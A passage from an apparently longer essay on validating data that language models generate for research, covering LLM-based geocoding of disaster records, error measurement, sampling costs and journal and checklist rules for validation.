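The disaster database EM-DAT lists the affected places as free text. One entry may name a province and two towns, and contain a spelling mistake. Three projects have tried to turn this text into map areas, and only the latest used a language model.

*GDIS, a global dataset of geocoded disaster locations* (2021) lists 39,953 locations for 9,924 disasters from 1960 to 2018. It matches place names to GADM, a database of administrative boundaries. About half of the locations were processed by hand.

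In *Geo-Disasters*, Teber, Weynants and colleagues (2025) geocoded 9,217 climate-related disasters from 1990 to 2023. Where they could, they used the area codes that EM-DAT staff had attached to events since 2000. For the remaining events, they searched GeoNames. They then compared the result with GDIS. For 2,835 of the 5,620 events in both datasets, just over half, the mapped areas overlapped by less than 90%.

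Some of these differences are clear errors in GDIS. It maps Hurricane Irma, which struck the United States in 2017, to places as far away as California and Wisconsin, although EM-DAT lists only Florida. Matching by name is especially risky in the United States, where 1,730 of the 3,144 counties share their name with a county in another state.

GDIS uses different boundaries from Geo-Disasters and sometimes a more detailed level. If GDIS maps a flood to a town and Geo-Disasters maps it to the surrounding county, both can be right even though the areas hardly overlap. So GDIS isn't necessarily wrong about half of the events just because the two datasets disagree about half of them. To estimate its error rate, someone would have to read EM-DAT's text for a random sample of the 2,835 events.

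Ronco, Delforge and colleagues (2025), in *Subnational Geocoding of Global Disasters Using Large Language Models*, built the third version, LLM-GeoDis. It covers 14,215 disasters from 2000 to 2024, or 92% of the EM-DAT entries that name a location. The process has four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the location text and the country. It corrects spelling, separates the places and sorts them into states or provinces, counties and towns.
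2. A program looks up each place separately in GADM, OpenStreetMap and Wikidata.
3. It gives each location a reliability score from 0 to 4, based on how many of the three sources list the place and how well their locations agree.
4. It converts the results to GADM's boundaries.

The model never outputs coordinates, so it can't drop a minus sign. It can still leave out a place, assign a town to the wrong province or choose the wrong level.

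### What agreement can and can't measure

Ronco and colleagues compared both their results and GDIS with the areas that EM-DAT's staff had coded by hand. For each disaster as a whole, they divided the area that two versions share by the total area that the two cover. The result is 1 if the areas are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

| Compared with the manual codes | GDIS | GPT-4o and GADM | GPT-4o and OpenStreetMap |
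|---|---|---|---|
| Single locations entirely outside the disaster area | 5.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Disasters with no overlap at all | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Median overlap for whole disasters | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

GDIS matches the extent of the manually coded disasters more closely, but the GPT-4o versions in the table less often put a location in an entirely different place. The Wikidata points do worse, with 12% falling outside the disaster area.

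None of these figures is an accuracy rate. The overlap for whole disasters is too strict, because a correct town lowers the score if the human coder entered the province. The test for single locations is too lenient, because any district in that province would pass, including one that the disaster never reached. The manual codes may also contain mistakes, as Ronco and colleagues acknowledge. At least 5,800 of the 14,215 disasters have no manual codes, so the comparison can't cover the events for which the new dataset is most useful.

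The reliability score has a different weakness. All three searches start from the same GPT-4o output, so they are not independent checks on it. Suppose EM-DAT lists a tornado in "Springfield", meaning the city in Missouri, and GPT-4o assigns it to Illinois. All three searches will place Springfield, Illinois, in the same location, so the wrong city will get a high score.

Ronco and colleagues acknowledge that the score can also be low when the location is right, for example if only OpenStreetMap lists a village. The score mainly measures how well the three sources cover a place and agree about its position.

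Geo-Disasters instead gives each location a quality flag from 1 to 4, based on how it obtained the location. Flag 1 means that the code came from EM-DAT's staff, and 39,225 of the 45,121 locations have it. Flag 3 can mean that the program matched the location's name to one with a similar spelling. A disaster gets the flag of its least certain location. Users can tell from the flags what kind of mistake to expect, but not how often each kind occurs.

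Scores and flags are still useful for deciding what to check. A team could draw 100 random places from each score or flag and have someone locate them using EM-DAT's text. The results would show whether places with high scores have fewer errors. Anyone could do this for *LLM-GeoDis*, since the published files include the original text.

### Regions with little documentation

Models learn from text, and some regions have much less of it than others. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) found that models reconstructed travel routes less well in the Global South, with gaps of up to 50% between Africa and North America. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) found more false answers about Cairo, Kabul and the Bolivian city of Sucre than about major cities such as New York.

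A gazetteer may not remove the gap, because gazetteers also have less detail for some regions. Cafferata and colleagues tested their agent on 969 place names from humanitarian reports. The agent failed to locate 25% of the names in low-income countries to within 161 km, compared with 7% in high-income countries. By continent, the failure rate was 25% in Africa, 24% in Asia, 6% in the Americas and 0% in Europe.

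The older program failed more often than the agent in every group. The gap was largest in rich countries, where the older program had its highest failure rate, 65%. The figure for Europe is probably based on very few names, since Europe had less than 2% of the places in the full set of documents. The reviewers also built the reference data by going through the two programs' answers, which may have made them more willing to accept a plausible answer.

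Accuracy also depends on factors other than wealth. After training on about 22,000 Spanish records, Fernando and colleagues' model placed 76% of Mexican specimens within 10 km. With about the same number of records from the whole United States, it placed only 35% within that distance, but a version trained on New York state alone placed 85%. Fernando and colleagues attribute these differences to how densely the training records covered each area.

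Ronco and colleagues report that LLM-GeoDis performs consistently across world regions, with no evident bias towards rich or well-documented ones, but they give no accuracy figures by region.

### Joining misplaced events to other data

Researchers mostly geocode disasters to combine them with other data. Teber and colleagues list rainfall, population, income and infrastructure as examples, and mention a study that used geocoded floods to link income inequality to flood deaths. In such a study, a flood placed in the wrong district is also matched with the wrong rainfall and income data.

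Randomly misplaced events usually make a real relationship look weaker, as evenly spread labelling errors do. Suppose districts with a flood had 200 mm of rain in the week of the flood and all others had 50 mm. If 20% of the floods are recorded in the wrong district, the measured difference in rainfall shrinks from 150 to about 120 mm.

Errors of level can do more damage. Suppose the flooded district, which had 200 mm of rain, is one of ten equal districts in a province, and the geocode gives only the province. Rainfall averaged 65 mm across the province, so the flood appears to have followed only 65 mm of rain. Marking all ten districts as flooded would add nine false floods to the data.

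Leaving out events without a district also changes the mix of disasters in a study. In LLM-GeoDis, 55% of the records identify only a state or province. A study that kept only the more detailed records would lose about two-thirds of its records on weather and climate disasters, such as storms and droughts, but a much smaller share of its records on industrial and transport accidents.

Differential error can make floods seem related to income when they are not. Suppose 500 floods hit poor districts and 500 hit rich ones. A geocoder fails to find 25% of the places in the poor districts and 7% of those in the rich ones, and assigns those floods to the provincial capital, which is a rich district. It will record 375 floods in poor districts and 625 in rich ones, so floods will seem two-thirds more common in rich districts. If it returned no location for those floods instead, the counts would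 be 375 and 465, a smaller but still false difference.

The median error would not show any of this, because the geocoder places most of the floods correctly. To check for these errors, the team can run its analysis twice on a random sample of events, once with the geocoder's locations and once with locations that people determined from the source text.

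## Should validation be a condition of use?

Whether to check a sample is usually up to the researchers. Eight of the 50 tasks in the survey of leading social science journals had no reported validation, and the papers still passed review. The case for making it compulsory has four premises:

1. Generated data contain errors, and nobody knows how many until somebody checks.
2. Benchmark scores, earlier studies and the model's own confidence don't reveal the error rate on a new collection.
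3. Errors of ordinary size can change a study's conclusions.
4. A modest probability sample measures the errors at a bearable cost.

If all four hold, generated data should not support a published finding until the researchers have checked such a sample. The conclusion also depends on the judgement that researchers should find out whether their data are good enough before they publish, if they can do so with fairly little effort. Few scientists would reject that judgement.

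This is an argument for measuring errors, not for setting a maximum acceptable error. The Global Climate Observing System, which sets requirements for climate data, treats these separately. According to Tyukavina and colleagues, its goal for land cover maps is an error of 5% per class, and it accepts at most 25% or 35%, depending on the type of map. But it requires an independent accuracy assessment of every such map, whichever of these levels the map reaches.

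### How well the premises hold up

Error rates in the projects described so far ranged from under 1% for some hospital records to 40% for the place and time of floods in Groundsource. A researcher starting a new project knows little more than that its error rate probably lies in that range. The first premise doesn't apply if people check every value, as they can in a small systematic review, because then there is nothing left to estimate.

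The second premise has good support. The same model can have a precision of 46% on one collection and 95% on another just because the class is rarer in the first. A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to its accuracy, and Desai and colleagues cite several studies in which the two did not match. Rerunning the model doesn't help much, because it tests only repeatability. Earlier results are still useful, though. If a model was 95% accurate on last year's reports from the same newspapers, it will probably do well on this year's, and a small check may be enough to confirm it.

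Evidence for the third premise comes mainly from Baumann and colleagues, who found that labels from the best models they tested led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. In the European harvest dispute, a change in a map's algorithm helped inflate a reported trend. But some differences are too large for ordinary errors to produce. Suppose a model labels 40% of reports from one country as protests and 10% of those from another. If the true shares were equal, the error rates in the two countries would have to add up to at least 30%. Coders who checked 100 random reports from each country and found five errors in each could rule that out, because the 95% interval for each error rate would end at about 11%. Large differences therefore still need to be checked, but a small sample is enough.

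### What 1,000 checked items cost

The fourth premise depends mostly on how long each item takes to read. Suppose two coders label 1,000 items and disagree on 150, and an adjudicator spends twice as long on each of those. Each coder also needs an eight-hour day of practice with the codebook, and everyone earns $25 an hour. (These figures are assumptions.)

| Minutes per item | Two coders | Adjudication | Practice | Total | Cost |
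|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 hours | 5 hours | 16 hours | 54 hours | $1,360 |
| 2 | 67 hours | 10 hours | 16 hours | 93 hours | $2,320 |
| 5 | 167 hours | 25 hours | 16 hours | 208 hours | $5,190 |
| 15 | 500 hours | 75 hours | 16 hours | 591 hours | $14,780 |

Checking the model's labels on 1,000 news reports takes 93 hours, or a little over two weeks of one person's work. That is less than 3% of the time one coder would need to read 100,000 reports at two minutes each. Paying for those 93 hours costs more than 200 times the ten dollars needed to label every report with the model in Halterman and Keith's protest example, which may be why validation feels expensive. It is fairer to compare the check with the whole study. If the study takes one researcher half a year, or about 1,000 hours, the check adds about 9% to that time.

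Map makers expect to spend more on validation. The CEOS guidelines of 2006 suggested at least a third of a project's cost and effort, and the current protocol advises at least 30% of the budget. Tyukavina and colleagues want teams to set this money aside before they start mapping and to keep it separate from the money for training data. Thirty percent would often be more than a simple text project needs, but it may be too little for a project that needs doctors to read long patient files.

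Many studies can also manage with fewer than 1,000 items. On the same assumptions, checking 200 news reports takes about 31 hours, half of which is practice, and is enough to estimate an accuracy of 85% to within five percentage points.

The premise fails for the recall of very rare classes. In the earlier example of attacks on journalists, two coders would each have to read 10,000 random reports to find 100 attacks. This would take them 667 hours, and stratified sampling would save only part of that time. A reasonable rule would therefore accept a wide interval if researchers report it and don't claim more than it supports.

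### Objections

Human coders make mistakes too, and journals have long published hand-coded data without an error matrix. Five of the papers that Desai and colleagues surveyed did not report how well the people who produced the reference labels agreed. It is fair to call it a double standard to require validation only of models, but that is a reason to ask more of human coding, not less of models. When people label a whole collection, a second coder can label a random sample, and the team can report the disagreements. There are also two reasons to be stricter with models. A model that misreads the codebook can affect every label, whereas one of ten human coders who misreads it affects only a tenth of them. A researcher can also use a model to relabel a collection for a few dollars, and repeat this until the desired result appears.

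The objection that models now label better than people is harder to answer. Ornstein's *How to Train Your Stochastic Parrot* reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 performed about as well as experts and crowd workers on political texts, at a fraction of the cost. Models have improved greatly since. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of how political scientists use language models, argues that researchers have to rethink their standards.

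A badly written validation rule could make results worse. Suppose a model is right about 98% of yes-or-no labels, coders are right about 95%, and their errors are independent. The model and the coders will agree on 93% of items. If the team treats the coders as the standard, it will count every disagreement as the model's error, although the model is right in 72% of them. A statistical correction would then move the results towards the coders' mistakes.

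The rule should therefore require the best reference that the team can reasonably get, such as the blind expert review described earlier. If the model is better than the coders, the reference will match the model's labels in most of the cases where the model and the coders disagree, and the team will have evidence for its claim. Without a check, the team is guessing that the model is better than the coders on a new collection. For simple classes, where that guess is probably right, checking 100 or 200 items may be enough.

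Some labeling questions have no single right answer. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, note that this is common even in medicine. A team can still measure how much competent readers disagree, whether the model's labels fall within the range of the readers' labels, and whether the finding holds under each reasonable interpretation. If readers agree no more often than by chance, as with emotive rhetoric in the experiment described earlier, a sample can't establish that the labels are accurate. But it shows that a single label per text is the wrong way to measure the concept, which is better to learn before publication.

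Cost is a more serious problem for researchers with little money. Ninety-three hours is a lot for a doctoral student without a grant, and paid coders may be hard to find for a language that few researchers read. But exempting these researchers would leave errors unmeasured in some of the places where errors are most common, such as the low-income countries where a geocoding agent failed to locate 25% of place names. A smaller check seems better than none. One coder can label 300 short reports and a second can label 60 of them in a total of 12 hours, plus practice. Funders can pay for larger samples, and teams that study the same collection can share one.

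Researchers may also treat a rule as a box-ticking exercise. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* scored 23 studies against the medical checklist described below and found that many left out details of the model and prompt. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies of chatbots. Only one referred to a reporting guideline for language models, and none published its prompts in full. These reviews suggest that publishing a checklist is not enough, though they don't prove that checklists fail, because some of the work may have been done before the guidelines existed.

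Reviewers can't easily tell whether authors ticked a validation checkbox honestly, but they can check numbers. If authors have to publish the error matrix and the reference label for each checked item, anyone can recalculate the results and reread a few items. Authors who only pretended to validate would have to invent data, which is misconduct and much riskier than falsely ticking a box.

Finally, researchers who are only exploring a collection need less validation. Someone looking for an interesting pattern, or for ten good examples of a protest slogan, isn't yet making a claim that wrong labels could undermine. This objection is right, and it is the main reason to make the requirements depend on how the labels are used.

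### What map makers already require

CEOS grades the validation of maps in four stages. Tyukavina and colleagues describe them for land cover:

- **Stage 1:** The team compares the map with a small sample, which need not be a probability sample, and doesn't have to publish the results.
- **Stage 2:** The team uses a probability sample, typically of more than 30 locations, that covers the whole period of the map, and publishes the results in a peer-reviewed journal. Some of the work may be flawed or poorly described.
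- **Stage 3:** The assessment follows good practice throughout, and the team reports standard errors.
- **Stage 4:** The team repeats the assessment whenever it updates the map or adds a year.

A map doesn't have to pass through the stages in order, and the protocol recommends that makers of new global maps aim directly for stage 3. CEOS has no power to punish anyone who ignores this, but its specialists keep a public list of maps that have reached at least stage 2, and they can leave out maps with a flawed or undocumented assessment. Reputable journals add some pressure because they seldom publish a large map without validation.

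Tyukavina and colleagues also list 12 widely used global maps and what their makers have done.

| | Yes | Partly or unclear | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Method well described | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Reference data public | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Validation updated | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Every map has some validation, which is a large change from the 1970s. But for most of them, outsiders can't check the reference labels, and nobody has repeated the assessment for later versions. The grading is also lenient in places. Stage 3 requires a probability sample, but one map is listed there although its makers compiled their reference data from existing datasets.

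The list includes only well-known and fairly recent maps, so compliance is probably worse elsewhere. For text research, it suggests that accuracy figures will be easier to get than reference labels. Journals have more influence over authors before publication than afterwards, so that is the time to ask for both.

### Rules for generated data

Norms for generated data are much newer. According to BYU's *SPSA 2026* (2026), the announcement of a January 2026 roundtable, political scientists still lack best practices for validation, which leaves reviewers and funders unsure how to judge this work. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that tested language models for labelling or gave guidance on it. Of the 85 that recommended using them, 48 did not address validation.

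Some journals now have rules about disclosing AI use. The American Journal of Political Science's *AJPS AI Policy*, updated in August 2026, requires authors to declare any use of AI to collect, manage, process or analyse data, however minor. They must name the tool, describe the task, and state whether a person reviewed the output. They are responsible for its accuracy, and the editors can reject a paper for failing to disclose. But the policy doesn't require a validation sample or an error rate, so an author could comply by writing that a research assistant had looked over the labels.

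The editors' announcement, *Revised AJPS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy for Authors and Reviewers* (2026), may help to explain why the policy stops there. In their consultations, some political scientists welcomed AI at almost every stage of research, while others opposed nearly everything beyond copyediting. Both camps can accept a duty to disclose, and they might also accept a duty to validate, since it would neither ban the models nor let researchers use their output unchecked.

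Political Analysis' *Replication Guidelines* (2025) show that a journal can enforce a stricter rule. After accepting a paper conditionally, the journal has a replication team run the authors' code on their data, and it publishes the paper only if the team can reproduce the results. A regression on wrong labels would pass this check if its results were reproducible, but the same team could also check a validation sample.

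ICPSR (2024), a large social science archive, restricts which language models may process its data, based on whether the model's provider keeps the data and how secure the network is. The policy protects confidentiality and does not address accuracy. The FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024) is guidance from the US drug regulator on using health records and insurance claims to support decisions about medicines. *FDA finalizes guidance on RWD from electronic health records* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the final version adds advice on validating study variables and quantifying the effect of misclassification. Industry had asked for more flexibility, but the agency mostly kept to its draft. Of these rules, the FDA guidance comes closest to the argument above because it connects errors in a variable to the study's result.

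### Two reporting checklists

In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (July 2026), Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues present GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist. They asked a panel of experts, 68 in the first round and 80 in the second, which items to include, and kept those that won more than two-thirds of the vote. They acknowledge that some panel members were also authors.

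Human validation is one of the 14 items in the *GUIDE-LLM* checklist. In the template, authors describe who reviewed the output, how independently the reviewers worked, whether they saw all of it, a random sample or selected cases, how well they agreed, and whether their feedback was also used to revise the prompt. Honest answers to all of these would let a reader judge most validation studies. But authors may also answer "No" or "N/A", so they can complete the checklist without validating anything, as long as they disclose that.

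Two items that would help readers spot false findings are optional because they did not win enough votes: whether the model works differently across groups or languages, and whether it may have seen the test data in training. Researchers can therefore complete the main checklist without checking for differential error. Feuerriegel and colleagues intend the list as a minimum and plan to update it, so this could change. In the GUIDE-LLM instructions, they also recommend that researchers fill it in during the study, when a blank answer can still prompt them to draw a sample.

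TRIPOD-LLM, the medical checklist by Gallifant and colleagues, is longer, with 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 32 apply to every study. Authors who follow it report how many people labelled the data, what share of it more than one person labelled, how well the labellers agreed and what experience they had. They also report the model's performance on measures they chose in advance. The checklist is for studies that develop, adjust or evaluate a model, so someone who analyses a dataset that another team extracted may not think it applies.

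### A graded protocol

The protocol below combines the CEOS stages, the two checklists and the sampling methods described earlier. No journal or agency has adopted it, and its sample sizes are starting points. It follows the principle of Chehbouni and colleagues that people should judge a measuring tool by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose.

| Use | What to check | What to report |
|---|---|---|
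| Exploration | About 50 random items for each label of interest, with one reader | Model version and prompt, number of items read, errors found, and a statement that the labels are not validated |
| Filtering | A random sample of the discarded items, often 500 or more, from each group that the study compares | Numbers kept and discarded, and estimated recall with its interval |
| Variable in the main analysis | A probability sample that covers every group compared, drawn after the prompt is final, with two blind coders and an adjudicator | Codebook, prompt, model version and settings; sampling method and coder agreement; error matrix in population shares; precision and recall with intervals, by group; refusals; corrected and uncorrected results |
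| Dataset released to others | The same for each main language, region and period, with outside assessors if possible, and again for each new version | All of the above, plus reference labels item by item, the source and model version for every record, what one record stands for, and known problems |

The level of validation a label needs depends on whether a finding relies on it. A label used only as a control variable still belongs in the third row, because an error in it could change the result. Exploratory labels move there too once a paper reports a count or comparison based on them as a result. This is easy to overlook when a pattern noticed during a quick exploration becomes the subject of an article.

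Filtering has its own row because nobody sees the relevant items that a filter discards. One of the eight unvalidated tasks in the survey by Desai and colleagues was a filter. Suppose a model keeps 5,000 of 100,000 documents, 4,000 of them relevant. A coder reads 500 of the 95,000 discarded documents and finds nothing relevant. At 95% confidence, the discarded documents could still include as many as 570 relevant ones, so the filter's recall could be as low as 88%. Reading the 500 documents takes about eight hours at a minute each.

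For a variable in the main analysis, the most important requirement is separate validation results for each group. A team that can check only 400 documents for a comparison of two countries should usually take 200 from each, even if 90% of the documents come from one country. If the intervals are still too wide to rule out a false difference, the team should present the comparison as tentative or check more documents.

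A released dataset needs the most work because its producers can't know how others will use it. They can at least list the uses their sample supports. For example, a flood database might be accurate enough to compare countries but not districts, or complete from 2010 but not before.

### Who should do what

Producers, the people who run the model, are in the best position to validate the data because they have the source documents, the codebook and the complete output. If they publish their reference labels, later users don't all have to create their own.

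Users who download a dataset need their own sample if the producers' assessment doesn't cover the places, years and groups in their study. Tyukavina and colleagues also encourage map users to look through the published reference labels and tell the producers or the journal if any seem wrong. Users of generated data could do the same, and an hour checking 30 items would often be enough to find a serious misunderstanding of the codebook.

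Reviewers don't need to be experts on language models to ask whether the checked items are a random sample of the data in the paper, whether anyone used them to revise the prompt, whether the formulas fit the sampling method, and whether the errors differ between the groups the authors compare. If the answers aren't in the paper, the reviewer can ask for the error matrix before judging the conclusions.

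Journals can make validation a condition of acceptance. They should require a measured error rate for each generated variable that a finding depends on, but not a minimum accuracy. They can allow exceptions if the authors explain them in the paper, for example when it is illegal to show the documents to a second coder. If a journal has a replication team, the team can recalculate the error matrix from the item-level labels in minutes once the authors supply them.

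Funders can ask for a validation budget in each proposal that relies on generated data. They would also have to pay for repeat checks of datasets that grow every year, which map makers can seldom afford.
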